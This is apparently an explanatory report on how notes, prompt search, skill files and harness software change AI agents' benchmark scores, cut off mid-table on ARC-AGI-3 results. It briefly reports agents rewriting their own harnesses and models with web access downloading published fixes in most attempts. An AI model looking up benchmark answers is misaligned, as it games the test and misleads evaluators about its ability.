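Text in the context takes compute every time the model reads it, while fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once. Suppose the Tarn manual has 50,000 tokens, and fine-tuning on it takes as much compute as reading 50 million. If the model reads the whole manual for each question, fine-tuning takes less total compute after 1,000 questions. If retrieval picks out 1,000 tokens per question instead, that point comes after 50,000 questions. Reusing a stored cache also reduces the compute needed for the context. Preparing good training data adds to the compute needed for fine-tuning. For 542 facts, Synapse needed about 18 hours to generate its texts and another 8 hours of training on two H100 chips. For 1,536 facts, it needed 51 and 23 hours.

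Text that doesn't fit in the context window has to be either retrieved in parts or trained into the weights. But adding text can hurt performance well before the window is full. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets into the context, because longer contexts confused the model. In the table for ParallelEvents, giving Llama 542 facts instead of 32 helped it link facts but lowered its score on consequences by 12 points. Chlon and Huang found a similar effect in a network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes from points on their surfaces. Adding eight patches of points that missed an important detail nearly doubled the network's error at that detail, measured in bits. A single patch that included the detail removed almost all of the error.

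Fine-tuning can make a model forget. New information shares the weights with everything the model learned before, and the weights can hold only so many bits. Training on a narrow subject tends to damage other abilities, though a new fact doesn't necessarily displace an old one. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama only on material about 1,536 invented facts, its score fell from 74.2% to 38.6% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 44.5% to 39.5% on the MMLU Pro exam. Mixing in general training examples brought the scores back to 72.1% and 41.8%. In the experiment with 542 facts, the largest losses were in mathematics, computer science and chemistry, which news articles rarely cover.

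Testing only the new knowledge can miss this damage. A model trained with one alternative method correctly answered 82.4% of the questions about 150 new facts, close to the 85.6% with Synapse, but its MMLU Pro score fell to 14.9%. Zheng and colleagues added all the facts in a single batch, so their results don't show how losses build up when a model is trained on new information every week.

Correcting a fact in the weights is also harder than editing a manual, because the new training can change the model's answers about facts that should stay the same. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama to replace 100 real facts with false ones. The model then gave the intended answer to 76% of new questions that depended on the changed facts, but to only 10% of questions about related facts that hadn't changed. Adding examples of unchanged facts to the training data raised the second figure to 52% and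 left the first about the same.

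## Can an agent improve by keeping notes and rewriting its own software?

Facts in a model's weights are hard to correct, so an agent might do better to keep what it learns outside the model, as text or code. After each task, it would record what happened and save a lesson to load before the next one.

Such a lesson depends on some sign that the attempt failed. If a Tarn program crashes, the failure is obvious. But if it runs and plans a route that is ten kilometres too long, the agent can't learn from the mistake unless somebody checks the route.

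Memory in consumer chatbots spares users from repeating their preferences, but nothing checks whether the saved facts led to better answers. In 2023, researchers built agents that checked their results and used what they learned in later attempts. In Reflexion, a language model wrote comments on its failed attempts and read them before trying again. Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved short programs that had worked and reused them in later tasks.

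### Notes that grow one entry at a time

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ACE, which divides the work among three roles. The Generator attempts a task. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and works out what helped and what went wrong. The Curator turns these lessons into short entries for a file called the playbook, which the Generator receives with the next task. Each entry also records how often the Generator marked it as helpful or harmful.

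Ordinary code adds the new entries to the playbook, so the model never has to rewrite the whole file. This avoids what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse, which they observed in an older method that had the model rewrite all its notes after every task. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes.

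ACE was tested on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without notes and 46.0% with solved examples in its context. After building a playbook on training tasks, it averaged 59.4% on new tasks. The Reflector could see the correct solutions to the training tasks, but the average was still 57.2% without them. The same model filled all three roles, so these lessons came from running code and seeing what happened, not from a stronger model.

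When feedback is poor, the notes can do harm. One financial test asks the model to label terms in company reports with one of 139 categories. Notes written with access to the correct answers raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3%, but notes written without them raised it only to 71.1%. When the agent wrote its notes during the test, without correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. On a second test, of financial calculations, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 83.0% even without correct answers, probably because errors in a calculation are easier to notice.

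A growing playbook eventually needs pruning. ACE is supposed to remove near-duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the published code only adds entries and doesn't prune them effectively. The paper capped the playbook at 100 entries to keep the context from becoming too long.

### Searching for better instructions

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, treat the writing of instructions as a search. Their method keeps a pool of candidates, each of which is a full set of prompts for the same system, and never changes the weights. It divides the available tasks into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a selection set, which it uses to compare candidates. The pool starts with one simple candidate, scored on every selection task. GEPA then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

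1. Pick a candidate from the pool, and pick one of its prompts to improve.
2. Run the candidate on three tasks from the feedback set. Save the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. Give all of this to a language model and ask it for a better prompt, including any specialised facts and general strategies that the record reveals.
4. Run the changed candidate on the same three tasks.
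5. If its average score is higher than before, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The rule for picking a candidate in step 1 matters a lot. GEPA finds the top score on each selection task and keeps the candidates that reached it at least once. It then drops any candidate that another one equals or beats on every task and beats on at least one. If f(k) is the number of tasks on which a remaining candidate k has the top score, GEPA picks it with probability

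P(k) = f(k) / Σ_j f(j)

Suppose there are three tasks. Candidate A solves only the first, B solves the second and third, and C solves only the second. GEPA drops C because B solves the same task and one more. It then picks a candidate to improve, choosing A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Always picking B would leave unused whatever lets A solve the first task. On four sets of tasks, the open model Qwen3 8B averaged 48.8% with the original prompts, 54.9% when the search always improved the best candidate, and 61.3% with GEPA's rule.

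The resulting prompts can be long and specific. In one system, the model writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. The original prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version includes the instruction to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

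### Comparing prompts with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times, compares each score with the average, and changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely. GRPO used 24,000 runs for each set of tasks, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. The table shows Qwen3 8B's scores.

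| Test | Original prompts and weights | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

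GEPA scored about six points higher on average. Its largest leads were on the two tests that involve searching for documents, where the original prompt barely explained the task. On the two mathematics tests, where the model hardly needs the task explained, GEPA was slightly ahead on one and six points behind on the other, AIME-2025. AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, each attempted five times, so six points is about two problems.

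Prompts may not beat training in general. The comparison used one small model, and GRPO mostly trained it with LoRA rather than updating all the weights, although full training gave a similar gap on a version of HoVer. Some other projects have used hundreds of thousands of runs for GRPO. The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA got a written list of the documents that the system still had to find, whereas GRPO got only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that more detailed criticism may improve a search whether it changes prompts or weights. It also cites a 2026 study in which GRPO did better than a simpler prompt search on some tasks.

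GEPA also needs enough calls to improve a prompt. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that with 250 calls, GEPA returned the original prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs. With 1,000 calls, this happened in 5% of runs.

Developers can train a model's weights and improve its prompt together. On a hard version of HoVer, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports 16.4% accuracy after reinforcement learning alone and 19.3% when GEPA then improved the prompt. Alternating between the two during training gave 21.2%. But accuracy fell to 17.9% when the jointly trained model used a prompt written for the original model, so a successor model may need its notes rewritten.

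GEPA has also helped models write fast programs for chips, the task on which *SIA* found that training helped much more than a better harness. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new AMD chip and measured how much of the chip's vector-processing capacity the programs used. The average was 4.25% after up to ten attempts with error messages, 16.33% when the harness also retrieved pages from technical manuals, and 30.52% with GEPA. A single prompt from GEPA gave 26.85% without any retrieval. GEPA could draw on the manuals while writing that prompt, so the prompt may contain outside knowledge. GEPA also refined the prompt on the tasks used for the final score, so the result doesn't show how well the prompt would work on new tasks. Still, written instructions substantially improved the model's performance on a specialised kind of programming without changing its weights.

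### Skill files from experts and from models

The agent in AppWorld learned from its own attempts, but a skill file can instead hold an expert's method. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such files help on 87 tasks in eight fields, ranging from analyzing laboratory data to company accounts. Each task came with skill files for that kind of work, and an automatic test checked whether the agent had succeeded. To keep the files from containing the answers, Li and colleagues required contributors to write them independently of the tasks, and rejected files that included task-specific numbers or expected outputs.

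Researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, each with and without the skill files. The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points, and the gains also varied by field.

| Field | Gain in points | With skill files | Without skill files | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
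| Media production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think that skill files help most with specialised procedures that are rare in training data, and least in fields that the models already know well. That would explain the small gains in software engineering and mathematics. Success rates on some individual tasks rose sharply, in one case from 1.9% to 94.4%. But agents did slightly worse on 13 of the 87 tasks when given skill files, in some cases because the file prescribed a method too elaborate for the agent to carry out.

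Tasks with short or medium-length files gained about 20 points, while those with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. Zhang and colleagues, however, argue that models using ACE do better with long, detailed playbooks. Neither result isolates the effect of length. A playbook's entries are lessons from similar tasks, whereas much of a comprehensive manual may be irrelevant to the task.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skill files before solving each task. The agents did worse with these files than with none. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 lost 8.1 points, Codex with GPT-5.5 lost 11.3, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11.5. The same agents gained 18.2 to 24.8 points from the experts' files. Some of the self-written files contained errors stated with confidence. In other cases the agent never opened the file, or writing it took effort away from the task.

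A model can't improve much by writing down what it already believes. The agents in SkillsBench wrote their files before attempting the tasks, so they had little chance to record lessons from failed attempts. ACE could learn from the results of running code, and Ctx2Skill could learn from a document and graded exercises.

### Most public skill files made no measurable difference

SkillsBench probably overstates how much a typical skill file helps, because Li and colleagues excluded tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, and each task came with files chosen to suit it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a design for a new benchmark, makes a similar criticism of the evidence in general. In practice, an agent has to choose from whatever files are installed, and it often has memories from earlier work.

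*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 98 existing public skill files for software engineering, each paired with a real code project. A language model wrote ten programming requirements for each file, along with automatic tests. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every requirement with and without the file. On average, the agents passed 76.6% of the tests without the files and 76.9% with them.

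Han and colleagues tested whether each file had a reliable effect by using the ten differences it made, one for each requirement. If a file does nothing, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. They tried all 1,024 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the differences and counted how many gave an average at least as far from zero as the real one. If fewer than 5% did, they classed the file as helpful or harmful. By this standard, four files helped, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect.

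With only ten requirements per file, the test can miss small effects. Even if none of the 98 files did anything, we'd expect it to flag up to about five by chance, so some of the six effects it found may not be real. The clearest success is a file about a configuration library called Viper, which raised the share of tests passed from 59.6% to 77.3% and helped in all four combinations. The requirements called for that library, and without the file, half of the runs never added it. The most harmful file lowered the share by 17.0 percentage points. Its templates overrode the task's instructions, which led agents, for example, to put required files in the wrong place.

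A skill file's effect also depended on the harness. When Han and colleagues ran Kimi-K2.6 in two harnesses, 40 of the 98 files helped in one and hurt in the other, though many of those effects were tiny. Much of the difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from what the models already know. They have already learned most of the programming habits in public skill files during training. A file about Tarn would contain something new, so its effect should be more like that of the natural-science files in SkillsBench.

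### An agent that rewrites its own harness

An agent that can write code can also rewrite its own harness. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the levels completed and how few actions the player needed compared with people.

Each model first used a standard coding program to write a harness for itself. It then played five development games with that harness and received the logs, scores and costs. It could then rewrite any part of the code, play the five games again and revise once more. Nobody edited the code or gave advice. Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions on twenty other games, on which the model never received feedback. They ran each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort three times, which produced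 27 series of harnesses, or lineages.

The two revisions added an average of 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have improved the average score on held-out games at all. The two sets of games were about equally hard at the start, with average scores of 26.13 and 24.54. Most of the apparent progress was therefore specific to the five games the models had practised on.

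The averages combine large gains and large losses. In one lineage, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changed how its harness handled memory, observations and limits on actions, and its held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56. In another, the same model at a higher reasoning effort cut the harness's memory and made each call to the model independent. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. Altogether, 15 lineages improved and 12 got worse. Ten tests of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so some of the smaller changes are noise.

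The models could have kept the old version but never did. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead picked whichever of the three versions had scored highest on the development games, the held-out gain was 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. This rule kept the original harness in nine lineages. They thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a fresh test. But it suggests that saving the old version, and replacing it only if the new one does better, would be a simple improvement.

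Much better harnesses are possible with the same weights. With Claude Opus 5, the twice-revised harnesses averaged 39.95, while Tycho, a harness that people helped to design, scored 100 on every public game. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Tycho's designers used all of those games when designing it. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, had little left to gain. It scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with harnesses it had written itself, and 99.9 with a simple official one.

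### Do the gains keep accumulating?

Two revisions are too few to tell whether an agent could keep improving for months. Lehmann and Vahdati cite two longer experiments with opposite results. In a test called SEAGym, an agent completed 39 of 40 planned updates to its harness, but its success rate on test tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points. In a project called RRSI, improvements carried over to new tasks through 20 to 40 rounds. RRSI limited the size of each edit and accepted an edit only if the gain outweighed noise and cost.

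Searches for better prompts seem to level off sooner. *P²O* (2026) reports a run in which GEPA's best prompt stopped improving after about eight rounds. Repeating the same tasks also adds little. In AppWorld, ACE averaged 56.8% after one pass through the training tasks and 59.4% after up to five. This isn't surprising, since a fixed set of tasks contains a limited number of lessons. An agent that keeps getting new kinds of work has more to learn, but it also has more chances to save a bad note, and it rarely has test tasks that would reveal the mistake.

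### Whose ability grows?

A system can also improve because a better model wrote its software. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models such as Opus 4.7 build harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks came from four benchmarks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. A typical question might ask where Anne thinks Bob will look for an apple that somebody moved while he was out of the room. Each builder had 195 solved examples to practise on. The best harness raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 0.49 to 0.91 without changing its weights.

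However, most of the gain came from giving the small model less to do. The harnesses sorted questions by type, enforced the answer format and moved much of the reasoning into ordinary code. For example, a program can work out where someone thinks an apple is by keeping a list of who was in the room when it was moved. One of the four benchmarks was so regular that the best harnesses reduced it to rules. The remaining mistakes were mostly on questions that are hard to turn into rules, such as what one person thinks another thinks a third believes.

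Capability nearly doubled, if it means what the whole system can do. But GPT-5.4-mini would presumably do no better than before on a question the harness didn't cover. The builder supplied the understanding of these puzzles, and builders that used more reasoning effort produced better harnesses. So GPT-5.4-mini didn't need new weights, but the gain depended on a stronger model's weights.

This kind of help works less well when nobody can prepare the reasoning in advance. A harness for unfamiliar games can't contain their rules, so the model playing has to discover them itself. Good software may therefore not be enough for a weaker model. Lehmann and Vahdati gave harnesses built by GPT-5.6 Sol to two other models, Terra and Luna, and neither played any better. Bad software can also hold back a capable model, as when Sol scored close to zero with harnesses built by Claude Sonnet.

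Notes from a weaker model can help a stronger one. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B, and its average score rose from 53.0% to 62.0%. When GEPA developed prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly, the score was 65.2%. Qwen3 8B had no greater skill to pass on, so the gain must have come from what GEPA's search had found out about the tasks, which GPT-4.1 Mini could use without new weights.

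## How much of a benchmark score comes from the model, and how much from the software around it?

Leaderboards usually list one score per model, but the score also depends on the harness, so Zhang and colleagues write it as B(M, H). Suppose a company releases a new model and a new harness on the same day, and its score rises by 30 points. You can't tell from the old and new scores alone which of the two produced the gain.

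### Two models, each with two harnesses

To separate the effects, researchers can test an old and a new model on the same tasks, each with a plain harness and with a better one. The four scores give two kinds of difference:

harness effect for model M = B(M, better) − B(M, plain)

model effect with harness H = B(new, H) − B(old, H)

The main effect of the harness is its average effect across the two models, and the main effect of the model is its average effect across the two harnesses. The interaction is the harness's effect on the new model minus its effect on the old one. If the interaction is positive, the new model gains more from the better harness, and if it is negative, the old model gains more and can catch up.

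Suppose the old model solves 20% of a set of Tarn exercises with the plain harness and 40% with the better one, while the new model solves 50% and 90%. The better harness adds 20 points for the old model and 40 for the new one, so its main effect is 30 points and the interaction is 20. The model's main effect is 40 points. The total gain is 70 points, but there is no single correct way to divide it. If the company upgrades the harness first, the harness adds 20 points and the model adds 50. If it upgrades the model first, the model adds 30 and the harness adds 40. The main effects are averages over these two orders, which give the same split only when the interaction is zero.

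### ITBench: the weaker model caught up

In *StarHarness*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 improve a harness for ITBench, a set of 40 tasks in which an agent uses alerts, measurements and event records to look for the cause of a failure in a computer system. GPT-5.4 read the logs of earlier attempts and proposed one change at a time, and the software kept a change only if it improved the results. The researchers then tested the finished harness with other models without adapting it further.

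| | Default harness | Improved harness | Harness effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 79.4% | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% | 78.7% | 27.9 |
| Model effect | 17.7 | −0.7 | |

The main effect of the harness, the software around the model, is 37.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the model. The interaction is −18.4 points, meaning that the choice of model mattered less with the improved harness. With that harness, the models were practically tied, given that one task is worth 2.5 points.

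Much of this probably comes from one change to the harness, which added an overview that ranks the likely causes of a failure by the evidence for them. With the default harness, a model had to narrow down the causes itself, and the smaller model was presumably worse at that. Software written by a stronger model took over part of the work, as it did with the harnesses that Opus 4.7 built for theory-of-mind puzzles.

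GPT-5.4-mini is a small model as well as an older one, so GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are a better comparison of a model with its successor. GPT-5.4 improved from 40.0% to 75.0%, which reduced its deficit to GPT-5.5 from 10.8 points to 3.7.

The same method didn't close the gap on every benchmark. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, where agents update records in a company's IT service system, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 13.6% to 31.1% and GPT-5.5 from 37.8% to 48.5%. The small model with the improved harness still scored lower than GPT-5.5 with the default one. On AutomationBench, a set of finance tasks, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 29.6% to 70.0% and GPT-5.5 from 59.6% to 84.9%, which halved the gap between the two models.

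### CORE-Bench: the newer model pulled ahead

On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code of a published scientific paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard has pages reporting scores with two harnesses, *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code*. CORE-Agent is the Princeton team's own harness, which lets them run many companies' models in the same way. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

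| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Harness effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 46.7% | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | 35.6 |
| Model effect | 13.3 | 31.1 | |

On CORE-Bench, the interaction is +17.8 points, so the newer model gained twice as much from the better harness. The main effects are closer together than on ITBench, at 26.7 points for the harness and 22.2 for the model. The interaction also has opposite signs on the two benchmarks when we measure the share of missing points that the better harness recovered. On ITBench, it recovered 69% for GPT-5.4-mini and 57% for GPT-5.5. On CORE-Bench, it recovered 25% for Sonnet 4 and 62% for Opus 4.5.

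Opus 4.5 also belongs to a larger class of model than Sonnet 4. Its direct predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 51.1% with CORE-Agent and 42.2% with Claude Code. Compared with Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 appears 9 points worse when both use CORE-Agent but 36 points better when both use Claude Code.

The leaderboard's team offers two possible explanations in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Training can make a model dependent on a particular harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 this way, part of its gain from Claude Code came from new weights, even though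 the gain appeared only when the harness changed.

The Princeton team also found that its automatic grader had rejected several correct answers and that one task had become impossible. After corrections, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code scored 95.5%. The table omits this score because *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's main results page, gives a corrected score only for this combination.

### Harness swaps that changed little

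Other comparisons have found much smaller effects. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's time horizon. In February 2026, METR tested whether AI companies' own coding harnesses would lengthen the time horizons it had measured with its general harnesses. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which has the model propose several actions and rate them before it carries one out.

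To see how much the results depended on the choice of tasks, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what we'd expect if there were no difference. Codex produced a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed its result.

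Codex and Claude Code may have been at a disadvantage because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. Even so, METR's result suggests another explanation for the CORE-Bench scores. If Opus 4.5 does as well with a simple loop as with Claude Code, Claude Code may not be especially good, and CORE-Agent may have lowered the model's scores.

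Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points, while switching models within a harness changed it by 4 to 10 points. Most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance, but one harness, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

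Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same instructions and the same four skill files. The harnesses therefore differed in their tools and in how they managed context, but hardly in the information they gave the model about the work. ITBench's improved harness, by contrast, contained knowledge about the kind of work being tested. This may be the main reason some harness effects are so much larger than others, since fitting a harness to a task can add far more information than replacing one competent general harness with another.

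A harness can also do badly because it isn't properly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which five harnesses running the same model differed by 27.4 points. But one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A gap that large reflects a faulty connection more than it reflects the harness's design.

### How much a score changes when nothing changes

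Models generate text partly at random, so the same model and harness can solve different tasks on a second run. Liu and Han used such reruns as their baseline for comparison. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. One of their test sets was the 45 hardest usable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real programming errors.

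Rerunning a task changed its outcome, from pass to fail or the reverse, in a median of 13% of these tasks. Switching harnesses also changed a median of 13%, and switching models changed a median of 26%. On average over the seven models, no harness was clearly better than another.

Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other harnesses, possibly in part because OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when a long response was cut off. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. A harness that helps one model on one set of tasks may therefore not help another model, or the same model on other tasks.

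Even a large benchmark can mislead if researchers run it only once. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

The CORE-Bench scores imply that it also has 45 tasks, so we can use the rerun figure to estimate how reliable the comparison is. If a rerun changes about six outcomes, and each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the number of solved tasks will typically differ by √6, or about 2.4 tasks (5.4 percentage points). The interaction depends on four runs rather than two, so its typical error is √2 times as large, or nearly 8 points. The measured interaction is 17.8 points, more than twice that error. If CORE-Bench is about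 as noisy as Liu and Han's tasks, the newer model probably gained more from Claude Code, but we shouldn't rely on it having gained exactly twice as much.

### Tuning a harness to the test

Repeating a test doesn't correct for a harness that was fitted to its tasks. To limit such fitting, Esakkiraja and colleagues banned changes that contained answers or referred to particular tasks, and they held some tasks out of the harness's development. On ITBench, GPT-5.4 gained 45.0 points on the development tasks and 31.7 on the held-out tasks. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, it gained 22.0 and 15.1 points respectively. On AutomationBench, it gained more on the held-out tasks (29.3 points) than on the development tasks (23.0). Most of the improvement therefore carried over to new tasks of the same kind. But the scores for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 cover all 40 ITBench tasks, including those used in development,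 so they probably overstate how much the harness would help with new tasks.

Tools can also let a model look up the answers. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published correction in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off network access. If they had compared a harness with web search to one without, the first might have looked much better at programming simply because it could find the solution.

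### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

Outside knowledge is much less useful in ARC-AGI-3, the set of games for which Lehmann and Vahdati had models write their own harnesses. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers kept the games unfamiliar by leaving out words, numbers and recognisable pictures and by trying to avoid similarities with existing games. An agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell. It gets no instructions, not even about how to win.

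The games come in three sets. The 25 public games are for demonstration and are deliberately easier. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to officially test commercial models, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two completed every level, so the claim that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that everyone can.

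If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a actions, the level's score is

S = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An agent that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100%, up to a fixed limit. Levels an agent doesn't complete count as zero.

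Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the game's score is

E = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + 3 × S₃ + 4 × S₄ + 5 × S₅) / 15

and it can't exceed the weighted share of the levels completed. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first level, needs twice as many actions on the second and third, and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 15, or 15%. Even if it had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored only 40%. The total score is the average over all games, so a low total doesn't tell us how many levels the agent completed.

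When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models scored almost nothing on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%.

### The same weights at 13.3% and 38.3%

Sol's score puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished much more complicated commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, 2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply. The harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its earlier moves and short notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

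OpenAI changed two settings. It kept Sol's private reasoning in the context, and it had Sol summarise a long history instead of losing the start of it, a method called compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI didn't report how much each setting contributed.

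The measured harness effect was 25.0 points. The official 7.8% score comes from the harder semi-private games, so comparing it with 38.3% would overstate the effect as 30.5 points.

Sol improved without new weights or outside knowledge of the games. The retained reasoning contained conclusions Sol had drawn from its own play, and Sol wrote the summaries itself. The official harness had been discarding those conclusions, so the 13.3% score understated what the model's weights could do.

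### A common harness or the company's own?

The ARC Prize Foundation used such a bare harness because it wants to measure how well a general system handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. People who build a harness can put their own intelligence into it, by explaining a strategy or choosing the right tools, and a high score may then reflect their understanding of the games. The people who tested the games had no special tools either. A common harness also means that models from different companies play under the same conditions.

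An early experiment supports the worry about human help. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. These results show that the model could read the grid and make the right moves in the first game once it had a suitable strategy, but that the strategy didn't work for every game.

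OpenAI objects that its changes were not specific to these games. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex already use both settings. On this view, a test that deletes the reasoning measures the model in a condition few customers encounter. OpenAI recommends using its product settings to compare models, too. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but the argument is reasonable for anyone who wants to know how a product will perform.

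The common harness isn't entirely neutral. Its instructions included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," so a model could preserve its ideas by writing them in its visible reply. The official score therefore depends partly on how well a model takes notes, which a model trained to rely on private reasoning may do badly. The common harness is still clearly better for comparing models under equal conditions, but OpenAI's settings are better for finding out what a given set of weights can do, because they remove an obstacle without supplying a strategy.

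### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the model's visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
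|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
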